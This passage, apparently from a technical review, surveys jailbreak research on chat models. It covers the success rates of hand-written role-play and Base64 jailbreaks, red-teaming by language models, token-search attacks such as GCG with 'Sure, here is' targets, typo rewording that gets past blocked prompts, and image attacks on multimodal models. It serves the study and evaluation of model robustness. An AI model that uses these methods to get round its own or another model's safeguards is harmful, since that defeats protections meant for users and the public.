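There is also some doubt about which model they tested. The paper calls it "davinci-002", but OpenAI released a base model of that name only in August 2023, five months after the paper, according to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. The researchers probably used text-davinci-002. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. If so, the prompts transferred to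 a model with some instruction training but no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

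## Attacks in ordinary language, written by people and by models

People began sharing hand-written jailbreaks online in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Although they had only black-box access, their best prompts got the leading chat models of early 2023 to answer most harmful requests. Token searches such as ARCA looked weak by comparison.

### How often hand-written jailbreaks worked

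In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They first used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' own safety tests, so the developers had already had a chance to train against such requests. They presented each request in 30 ways, including the plain request, several controls and a few popular prompts from a website for sharing jailbreaks. They then tried the three strongest attacks on 317 new requests that GPT-4 and Claude had both refused when asked directly.

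The researchers labelled every response by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the harmful request. Refusals and unclear responses, such as those where the model misunderstood the prompt, did not count. They did not grade answers for quality, so a vague or inaccurate one could count as a success, although they describe the answers as often informative.

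| Attack | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | – | – |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Combination of four techniques | 69% | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| Combination of six techniques | 94% | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| At least one attack | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The last row shows what an attacker could achieve by trying several attacks on each request, 28 for the first set and three for the second. The success of single prompts varied much more. Another popular role-play prompt from the same website never worked on GPT-4 or Claude.

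For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that users had shared, taking them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets and covering December 2022 to December 2023. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest families of similar jailbreaks and combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Each model received every combination five times. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, and a general description of the topic did not count.

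| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The figures in the last column are unlikely to be due to luck, because each prompt's rate is based on 1,950 responses per model. The rates without a jailbreak are high because many questions concerned legal advice, financial advice or political campaigning, which the models often answered anyway. Questions about illegal activity are a clearer test. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of them without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average one and all of them with the best. On political lobbying, jailbreaks lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. Some jailbreaks gave the model a role in which it declined to write campaign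 emails.

Neither study ran a token search on the same requests, so the gap between people and programs can't be measured exactly. ARCA's low success rate on Vicuna was for producing a chosen toxic word, which is a different task from answering a restricted question. But the jailbreak results show that chat models were far from immune to attack, so their training alone is less likely to explain why token search failed.

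### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that a chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly.

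One such technique asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Zou and colleagues later used this idea to set the target of their token search. If a model opens its reply this way 1% of the time and then gives the harmful answer in 80% of those cases, the chance of a harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. If an instruction makes the model open this way 90% of the time, the chance rises to 72%, even though the model's behaviour after the opening has not changed.

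Wei and colleagues tested this idea with controls. On GPT-4, asking for an agreeable opening worked on 7 of the 32 requests, and asking for a neutral greeting worked on 2. With so few requests, that difference could be chance. A second comparison is more convincing, since instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked on 8 requests, while the same instructions in reverse worked on none.

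The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. The researchers' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, the attack succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. When only the request was encoded, the success rates were 9% and 0%.

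Complicated attacks worked less well on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the stronger GPT-4, but simple ones worked better. The same encoding succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 91% of the responses were unclear, mostly because the model could not decode the request. The combinations of techniques did not work on it either. The role-play prompt that succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

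Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not alone solve either problem. More capable models can interpret more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover them all. The training method also contributes to the conflict between objectives. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, with human feedback, it penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, so safety training had to compete with the base model's existing behaviour.

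The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for both causes is indirect, because they could not inspect the training of the closed models they tested. The two ideas are also broad, and the strongest attacks combined techniques of both kinds, so their success does not show how much each cause contributed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested combinations of attacks that a model could resist one at a time, and reports further support for mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for jailbreaks are still not sufficiently understood.

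### A language model that writes the attacks

An automatic attack can also use ordinary language. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to red-team another, which means attacking it to find its failures before others do. The attacking model, or red model, writes a question, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability r that the reply is offensive. The method needs no gradients from the target.

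Both the red model and the target were versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers compared four ways of generating questions:

- In zero-shot generation, the red model receives a one-line prompt that asks for a list of questions. It wrote 500,000 of them.
- In few-shot generation, the prompt also contains five of those questions as examples. The chance of picking a question is proportional to exp(r / 0.1), so one with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1.
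- In supervised learning, the researchers fine-tune the red model on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies.
- In reinforcement learning, they start from the fine-tuned model and reward it with −log(1 − r) for each question. The reward is 0.7 when r = 0.5 and 4.6 when r = 0.99. A penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages it from repeating one successful question.

The table compares these questions with 2,598 that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset. The overlap score (Self-BLEU) measures how much the questions resemble one another, so a higher score means less variety.

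| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning drew offensive replies slightly more often than people did, and its questions were almost as varied. With the weakest penalty, it drew them more than three times as often as people did, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

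The comparison favours the red model because it learned from the target's replies, whereas the people had written their questions while talking to other chatbots. The red model was also trained to score well on the same classifier that was later used to evaluate the results. But the two sources partly complemented each other. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

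The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. It labelled 84.5% of the utterances in that dataset correctly. When offensive replies are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make them seem much more common. If the classifier caught 85% of offensive replies and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, a reported rate of 3.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 2%. One of the replies the classifier most confidently rated as offensive said that the world would be better if someone had killed Hitler as a baby.

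Later work of this kind has the same problem. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a red model drew replies with high toxicity scores from Llama 2 Chat, while no human participant got a score above 0.5. But one of the sample replies, which scored 0.99, is a polite explanation that cats cannot be friends with humans.

Perez and colleagues' target, Gopher, was also only weakly aligned. It was trained on internet text and other sources, and the researchers turned it into a chatbot by starting each conversation with a prompt that described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and included a sample dialogue. Nobody had fine-tuned it to follow instructions or refuse requests, so it was not aligned in the sense used for the 2023 attacks.

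Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this difference matters. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared models of up to 52 billion parameters when people attacked them. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but models that were only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless did not. Success was also easier than in a jailbreak, because any offensive reply to any question counted. The results therefore show that a program can find readable attacks, but not that it could have attacked GPT-4 as well as people could.

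### What people had that token search lacked

People who write jailbreaks can use what they know about the model's abilities, such as that it can play a character, follow rules about format and perhaps read an encoding. A token search that starts from arbitrary text would probably never arrive at an encoded request. The model can't interpret a half-finished encoding, so the intermediate steps would do little to improve the score that guides the search.

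A person can also change the whole framing of a request at once, but a coordinate search has difficulty moving from one kind of prompt to a completely different one when the prompts in between are worse than both. The jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, while Zou and colleagues' searches used 20. Length alone does not seem to explain the difference in success, since longer jailbreaks were not significantly more successful.

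The third advantage is that a person can read the model's full answer and revise the prompt to fix what went wrong. The model may have misunderstood the request, refused because of a particular word, or agreed and then given a useless answer. The usual loss in a token search can't distinguish between these failures. Users also learned from one another through the comments under shared jailbreaks, which often discussed whether they worked. One Discord account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

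Programs could have some of these advantages too. Perez and colleagues' red model learned from scores for complete replies. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the sensitive phrases in a request so that they could disguise them. This attack succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude. None of these studies removed the advantages one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

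### Labour, patches and later comparisons

Writing attacks by hand takes a lot of work. Anthropic's 2022 study collected 38,961 attacks from people, whereas Perez and colleagues' red model could produce half a million questions without further human effort. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, nearly four-fifths of which had done so only once. Success rates for handwritten attacks leave out most of this labour because people rarely publish failed drafts, while researchers usually count the failures of a token search. A jailbreak's popularity matters less than one might expect, since 129 randomly chosen prompts from smaller families still averaged a 64.4% success rate on GPT-3.5.

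Developers can also train or filter against a jailbreak once it is public. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. They write that all the role-play attacks failed on Claude, although their table lists a 9% success rate for one of them. The defence also made Claude refuse a harmless request when it came inside one of these prompts.

The change in GPT-3.5 was larger. The average success rate of the 55 jailbreaks was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The best prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. The November model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts. But introducing typos into 10% of the words raised the best success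 rate to 85.7%, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on a blocked prompt.

People still had an advantage in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared human attackers with an automatic search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The comparison used 29 tasks involving prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads. People collectively succeeded on all 29 tasks and the search on 69% of them, though the best individual succeeded on only 75%. By July 2026, an OpenAI model trained to attack other models found more successful prompt injections than human red-teamers, according to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) in *GPT-Red*. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that the model misses.

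## The June 2023 test: did the models resist or did the attacks fail

When a token search fails on a chat model, either the training may have put harmful replies out of reach of any short prompt, or the search may have missed prompts that work. In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, a talk about a study posted on 26 June 2023, Carlini (2023) sums up these explanations as "The alignment worked" and "The attack is bad". The study, by Carlini and colleagues, first measured how often two existing attacks failed on a chat model, then tried to determine which explanation was correct.

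### The chat setting

Carlini and colleagues studied the worst-case behaviour of aligned models, so they accepted any input that produced the unwanted output, readable or not. They took harmless conversations between a person and an assistant from the public Open Assistant dataset and cut each one off after some number of rounds. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question. The fixed marker that opens the model's turn always came last.

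The targets were a random subset of the toxic comments from the ARCA study, each one to three tokens long. The models picked the most likely next token at every step, so a given prompt always produced the same response. An attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in that response.

The search had the narrower goal of making the response begin with the target. Scoring a whole response would be slow because the model generates it one token at a time. For a 200-token response, the attacker would need 200 forward passes and would then have to compute a gradient back through all of them. If the attacker fixes the opening words in advance, a single forward pass on the prompt and those words gives the probability of every target token. A response that opens with the toxic phrase also contains it, so meeting the narrower goal guarantees success. But the narrower goal may be harder to reach.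 A model might be easier to steer into swearing in its third sentence than in its first word, and scoring only the first words doesn't detect progress towards the third sentence.

### Results on three models

The researchers tested ARCA, which swaps real tokens, and GBDA, which adjusts token probabilities and then converts the result back to real text. They ran both on GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA and Vicuna, the only one they considered aligned.

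| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 1% |

GBDA did no better with its tokens before the question, where its highest rate was 12%, on GPT-2.

On LLaMA, ARCA's success depended heavily on the position of the attacker's tokens. It succeeded only 2% of the time when the question came between those tokens and the response, but it succeeded on most targets when the question was moved out of the way. LLaMA had no safety training, so that cannot explain the low rate. The most likely explanation is that the attacker's tokens had to influence the output from a distance, while the text in between made an ordinary answer more probable.

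Carlini and colleagues also blame the fixed marker for the low success rates. But on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded more often in their chat setting (67% and 84%) than in the original ARCA study (under 40%), which had no such marker. The later study also made success easier by giving ARCA 30 tokens instead of at most eight and by counting a match anywhere in the response. Neither study ran the same attack with and without the marker, so the marker's effect is unknown. The comparison of positions is better evidence that fixed text after the attacker's tokens makes an attack harder.

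In the second column, ARCA reached 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna with its tokens in the same place, so distance can't explain the difference. The gap is far larger than the paper's margins of error, which are 6 percentage points for LLaMA and 2 for Vicuna. Vicuna is LLaMA with further training on conversations, so this training probably made the attack much harder.

It is less clear whether chat training or refusal training was responsible. The paper describes LLaMA as trained to chat, but the release it cites is a base model, which treats the marker before the response as ordinary text to continue. Vicuna had learned from many examples to follow the marker with a new, relevant answer. It would be hard to make Vicuna open with an unrelated insult even if its training data had contained no refusals. Separating the two effects would require a third version of LLaMA, tuned to chat but not to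 refuse.

It is also unclear which model the researchers called Vicuna. The paper cites the original Vicuna, which learned by imitating ChatGPT's answers, but the appendix links to the announcement of StableVicuna, a separate chatbot trained further with human feedback. The difference could matter because Meade and colleagues later found that models trained on preference comparisons resisted optimised triggers much better than models trained by imitation.

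### A test with known answers

To find out whether the attacks were too weak, the researchers tested them on problems known to have solutions. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where developers had repeatedly announced defences that stronger attacks later broke. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares the evaluation of a defence to a mathematical proof. A critic can reject a proof by finding an error, without disproving the theorem. Similarly, a critic should be able to reject an evaluation by showing that its attack misses solutions that exist.

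Zimmermann and colleagues' test keeps most of the defended network and replaces only its last layer. They train the new layer to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered by the maximum amount the attacker is allowed. Every copy in the second group is then a successful attack on the new classifier, so an adequate search should find one. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed the test. In one case the attack found a solution only 4% of the time, which they traced to an error in the evaluation code. After they corrected the error and lengthened the search, the attack passed with a perfect score, and the defence's reported accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

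Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, used real solutions instead of planted ones. They tried every point on a regular grid in a small slice of the space around an image, then ran a gradient attack in the same slice. On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On a classifier with a defence that other researchers had already broken, a single run of the gradient attack found 63% of such images, while the grid search found 95%. The defence had made successful attacks harder to find by gradient but had not removed them.

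Carlini and colleagues adapted this second approach to text. They could not start from a toxic word, because even brute force might fail to find a prompt for it, so they worked backwards from outputs that the model had actually produced:

1. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack".
2. They placed many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million random ones when there were too many to try them all, and recorded the token that GPT-2 produced next each time.
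3. They kept pieces of text for which the next token was nearly always the same but occasionally different. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama", but if the preceding text opens a bracket around the name, it may be a closing bracket.
4. They made the rarest of these outputs the target, and asked the attack to find any sequence that produced it.

The attacker's tokens come before a fixed text that strongly favours another output, much as they do in a chat. The researchers set the prevalence of the target at one in a million, meaning that about one random sequence in a million leads to it. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 2.5 billion sequences, so about 2,500 of them would be solutions.

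The researchers built eight sets of tests, varying the number of tokens the attacker controlled (2, 5, 10 or 20) and the length of the target. Because the attacks did so badly, they then allowed them more tokens than the brute-force solution had needed. At ten times the length, an attack on a 10-token problem could use 100 tokens. The table gives the share of tests passed, averaged over the sets.

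| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the brute-force solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The paper lists brute force at 100% because the tests included only cases that brute-force search had already solved. If one sequence in a million works, a new search through a million random sequences would succeed only about 63% of the time. The paper does not report how many sequences ARCA and GBDA tried, so readers cannot tell whether they did better than random guessing with the same number of attempts. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend this comparison because it shows how hard a test is.

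### What the control implies for aligned models

The argument from the control to the aligned model has four steps:

1. Every test has at least one solution.
2. ARCA misses the solution in about 89% of the tests and GBDA in about 97%.
3. An attack that usually misses solutions will fail often whether or not a solution exists.
4. The failures on Vicuna are therefore poor evidence that Vicuna is robust.

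The first two steps are facts about the experiment, and a short calculation shows how much the third matters. Let r be the probability, before any attack, that some prompt within the token limit produces the target. Let s be the probability that the attack finds such a prompt if there is one. After a failed attack, the probability that a prompt exists is

P(prompt exists | attack failed) = r(1 − s) / (1 − rs)

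If r is 50% and s is 11.1%, a failed attack lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%, so the researchers have learned almost nothing from it. If s were 95%, a failed attack would lower the probability to about 5%, which would be good evidence of robustness.

The weak point is the value of s. ARCA's 11.1% comes from the small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, because brute force on larger models would have required too much computation. Zimmermann and colleagues had changed the defended network as little as possible so that their test would resemble the real task. In the text study, the control and the real task use different models. Their targets also differ, since the control uses rare but harmless tokens such as a closing bracket. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that if a test is too hard, even an attack strong enough for the real task will fail it.

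On the same GPT-2, ARCA produced 84% of the toxic targets when its tokens came after the question. If it also produced 84% of the reachable targets in Vicuna, a failure would lower the probability that the target was reachable, from 50% to about 14%, and the 8% would look much more like real resistance.

The control is probably the better guide of the two. Its fixed text strongly favours one continuation, and Vicuna's training has a similar effect after the marker, whereas nothing in particular discourages GPT-2 from starting a chat response with an insult. A larger and better-trained model is also unlikely to be easier to search than GPT-2, on which both attacks did best. But this is a judgement about similarity that the experiment did not test.

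Even if the control is fair, it only removes a reason to believe that Vicuna is robust and does not show that the missing prompts exist. The paper's abstract could suggest otherwise, because it follows a clause about attacking aligned models with the statement that "we can find adversarial inputs with brute force". But the brute-force search found harmless outputs of GPT-2, and nobody ran it on an aligned model.

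Carlini and colleagues note that ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the tasks they were built for, and that controlling an output at a distance is much harder. They do not conclude that the attacks are badly designed.

### Attacks through images

The researchers then attacked aligned open models that accept both text and images. Attacking through the images avoids the difficulty of searching over tokens. In MiniGPT-4, for example, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and another component converts these into vectors in the space of Vicuna's token embeddings. Vicuna then processes them alongside the embeddings of the user's text. The image therefore acts as a kind of soft prompt, which the attacker can submit through the model's ordinary image input.

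Every step from the pixels to the output probabilities is differentiable, so the attack needs no shortlists or rounding. The attacker starts from an image of random pixels and uses gradient descent to lower the loss on the target phrase. The experiment drew its toxic phrases and opening conversations from the same sources as the text experiment.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average change to the image |
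|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The last column gives the distance between the starting image and the final one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. An attacker doesn't need to keep this distance small, but the researchers report it as a measure of how easy the attack was. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the averages in the table differ only by factors of about 3 to 4.5.

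The attack could also change the content of longer answers. When the researchers asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, the models wrote a polite complaint if given an ordinary image and abuse if given an optimised one. MiniGPT-4 refused to explain how to get away with murder when there was no attack, but complied when given the optimised image. Its advice was poor, which the researchers put down to the model's limited ability.

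The text and image experiments differ in several respects, so the contrast between 8% and 100% does not isolate the advantage of continuous input. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison in the same month, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 with an optimised image and with 32 optimised text tokens, the number of positions an image takes up in that model. Both attacks minimised the same loss, the negative log-probability of 66 derogatory sentences, for 5,000 steps. The text attack used AutoPrompt's search and took about 12 times as much computation, yet its loss stayed higher.

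The researchers then combined each attack with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten responses to each and judged them by hand. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful.

| Type of instruction | Ordinary image | Optimised text | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 58.5% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 24.0% | 84.0% |
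| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 26.7% | 63.3% |

The image attack worked better than the text attack in every category. The text attack still more than doubled the model's compliance with instructions to attack identity groups, the subject of many of the 66 sentences, but it made the model less compliant on violence and crime than no attack did. MiniGPT-4 was also easy to attack, since it followed about half of the instructions on violence and crime when given an ordinary picture.

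Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, a harder target because Meta had trained that model extensively with human feedback. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, 9.2% of its outputs were toxic without an attack and 52.3% were toxic with an optimised image. More thorough safety training reduced toxic outputs when there was no attack, but it did not stop the attack from working.

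Images are continuous, and they also give the attacker many more possible inputs than text does. Qi and colleagues calculate that a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible values, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10¹²⁸ combinations. They caution that no one has proved images are easier to attack than text, and that better token search methods may narrow the gap.

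### The conjecture about better text attacks

Carlini and colleagues conjecture that an improved text attack "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". As evidence, they cite the image attacks, which show that some input vectors make these models produce harmful output, and the control, which shows that existing text attacks miss solutions that exist.

The step from images to text is the weaker part of the argument. An image can produce vectors that lie far from every token embedding, and in the earlier soft-prompt experiments, replacing such vectors with their nearest tokens could completely change what the model did. Safety training on text conversations may also protect a model less well against inputs that no text could produce. In principle, a model could be vulnerable to many vectors but to no sequence of 30 tokens.

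Hand-written jailbreaks partly fill this gap. The paper's ethics appendix notes that people had already found prompts that made production models such as GPT-4 emit harmful content, so text that defeats safety training existed for some aligned models. Those prompts were usually much longer than 30 tokens, and they obtained answers to harmful requests rather than a particular insult. Still, they make it unlikely that no text could break the models, so the main open question is how well the automatic attacks searched.

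The researchers propose their brute-force tests as a minimum standard that a text attack should pass before anyone treats its failure against a model as a sign of robustness. A month later, Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture more directly by getting the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to comply with nearly all of their harmful requests.

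## The July 2023 comparison of old and new optimisers on aligned models

Zou and colleagues tested AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ on the aligned 7-billion-parameter models Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. They gave all three methods the same target and number of tokens as their own search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), so differences in success should come mostly from the search. They left out ARCA, the better of the two attacks in the June study, so GBDA is the only method that both studies ran on an aligned model.

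### Three changes to the attack

The attack combined three changes. Each had appeared elsewhere in a similar form, and the researchers credit their results to the combination.

The new target was an agreeable opening that restates the request. If a user asked for a poem about rain, the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". A program can build such an opening for any request, whereas a complete answer would fit only one. Restating the request guards against suffixes that just change the subject.

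They also extended AutoPrompt's search from one position to all of them. In each step, GCG does the following:

1. It computes the gradient for every position in the suffix and shortlists the 256 tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss at each one.
2. It draws 512 swaps at random from all the shortlists together.
3. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered prompts and moves to the one with the lowest loss.

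In the published pseudocode, GCG switches to the best altered prompt even if that prompt has a higher loss than the current one. This may help it leave a prompt that no single swap can improve.

The last change was to optimise one suffix over several requests and models by adding their losses and gradients. The search begins with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. Each gradient has one number per vocabulary entry, so the attacker can add gradients from any models that share a tokenizer, even if their embeddings differ.

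### The search budget

Every method ran for 500 steps. AutoPrompt and GCG had the same budget of 256,000 candidates, or 512 per step, but drew them from pools of very different sizes:

GCG: 20 positions × 256 tokens = 5,120 possible swaps per step

AutoPrompt: 1 position × 256 tokens = 256 possible swaps per step

The larger pool helps when useful swaps are unevenly spread across positions. If 50 of the 5,120 swaps would lower the loss and all 50 are at the same position, GCG would draw at least one of them in about 99% of steps. If AutoPrompt picks positions at random, it would try that position in only 5% of steps.

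AutoPrompt cannot make 512 draws from 256 swaps without repeats. The paper's own description of GCG limits the number of draws to the shortlist size times the number of positions, which is 5,120 for GCG but only 256 for a search at one position. Yet it reports the same settings for both methods. If AutoPrompt drew its candidates independently, as GCG's pseudocode does, the expected number of different swaps per step is

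256 × [1 − (255/256)⁵¹²] ≈ 221

The same calculation gives about 487 different prompts for GCG, so AutoPrompt would have examined fewer than half as many with the same computation. Even if AutoPrompt had tested all 256 swaps, half of its 512 candidates would have been repeats. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later explanation by Zou, Wang and colleagues, mentions about 200 candidates per update. With that number, AutoPrompt could have avoided repeats, but the original paper consistently gives 512.

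The comparison therefore probably underrates AutoPrompt somewhat, but repeats are unlikely to explain all of GCG's lead. Spreading the tests across positions also helped in Su and colleagues' text-retrieval experiments, where the search at one position had 150 different candidates.

GBDA and PEZ had a different disadvantage, which was that they used much less computation. The researchers optimised 16 prompts at once with each method, starting from random values, and kept the best. Each step took one forward and one backward pass per prompt, for a total of 8,000 of each. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the total equals 24,000 forward passes, less than a tenth of what AutoPrompt and GCG used. But this is probably not the main reason GBDA and PEZ did poorly, because they also did worse than AutoPrompt in *Claudini*, which gave every method the same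 amount of computation.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat

The harmful strings and requests come from AdvBench, a benchmark the researchers built for the study. They wrote 100 strings and 50 requests by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an uncensored version of Vicuna and asked it for ten more.

The attacker's 20 tokens were the whole user message in the string test and a suffix to the request in the request tests. The researchers ran a separate search for each of 100 strings and each of 100 requests. They also optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

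| Test | Model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Exact string | Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Vicuna | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| Separate suffix for each request | Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, the 25 requests used in the search | Vicuna | 4% | 4% | 96% | 100% |
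| One suffix, the 25 requests used in the search | Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 36% | 88% |
| One suffix, 100 unseen requests | Vicuna | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, 100 unseen requests | Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

AutoPrompt nearly matched GCG on Vicuna when given the agreeable opening as its target. The gap of 4 percentage points on single requests is small enough to be chance. A search method from 2020 was therefore almost enough to break this model, and GCG gained little by drawing swaps from all positions.

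The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG is much clearer on exact strings. On Vicuna, the average loss on the target string was 2.9 for GBDA, 2.3 for PEZ, 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 0.1 for GCG. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical target token had a probability of about 6%, 10%, 61% and 90% respectively. For a 16-token string, the total probability would be about 0.03% with AutoPrompt and about 20% with GCG.

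The request test is easier than the string test. The user's request already contains most of the words in the target, so the suffix mainly has to make the model agree, and the model then writes the harmful part. In the string test, the 20 tokens have to convey the exact wording of the whole target.

The results only partly support the idea that the new target explains why token search worked in July after failing in June, because nobody ran AutoPrompt on the June task or gave ARCA an agreeable opening to aim for. GBDA is the only direct link between the studies. It made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic text 1% of the time in June and comply with single requests 4% of the time in July, so an easier target evidently does not help much if the search can't lower the loss.

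Both token-swapping methods were less successful on Llama 2 Chat. On single requests, GCG succeeded 56% of the time and the other method 45%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 requests per method. GCG's leads on exact strings and with one suffix for many requests are too large to be due to chance, although the comparison for many requests uses only one suffix per method.

The 84% success rate on unseen requests is surprisingly high, since suffixes made for individual requests succeeded only 56% of the time. Part of the explanation may be extra computation, because testing each candidate on up to 25 requests takes up to 25 times as many model runs. Optimising over many requests may also prevent the suffix from fitting one request too closely. Or the researchers may have happened to find an unusually good suffix.

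The paper's text sometimes disagrees with this table. It gives GCG's rate on exact strings from Llama 2 Chat as 57% in one place and 55% in another. It describes GCG as succeeding on the "vast majority" of single requests to that model, although the rate was 56%. It also describes GCG as uniformly better than the older methods, although AutoPrompt equalled it on unseen requests to Vicuna. None of these discrepancies changes the order of the methods.

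### Retests by other researchers

Meade and colleagues repeated the test of one suffix on many requests, using three GCG suffixes per model. On unseen requests to Vicuna, the best suffix succeeded 93.3% of the time and the average was 75.8%. On Llama 2 Chat, the best reached 59.7% and the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points. They attribute the difference from the 84% that GCG achieved in the original study to the random choice of 25 requests. The 38.0% average is close to the 35% that AutoPrompt's single suffix achieved in the original study, so the gap between the two methods in that study is weak evidence that GCG is the better search method.

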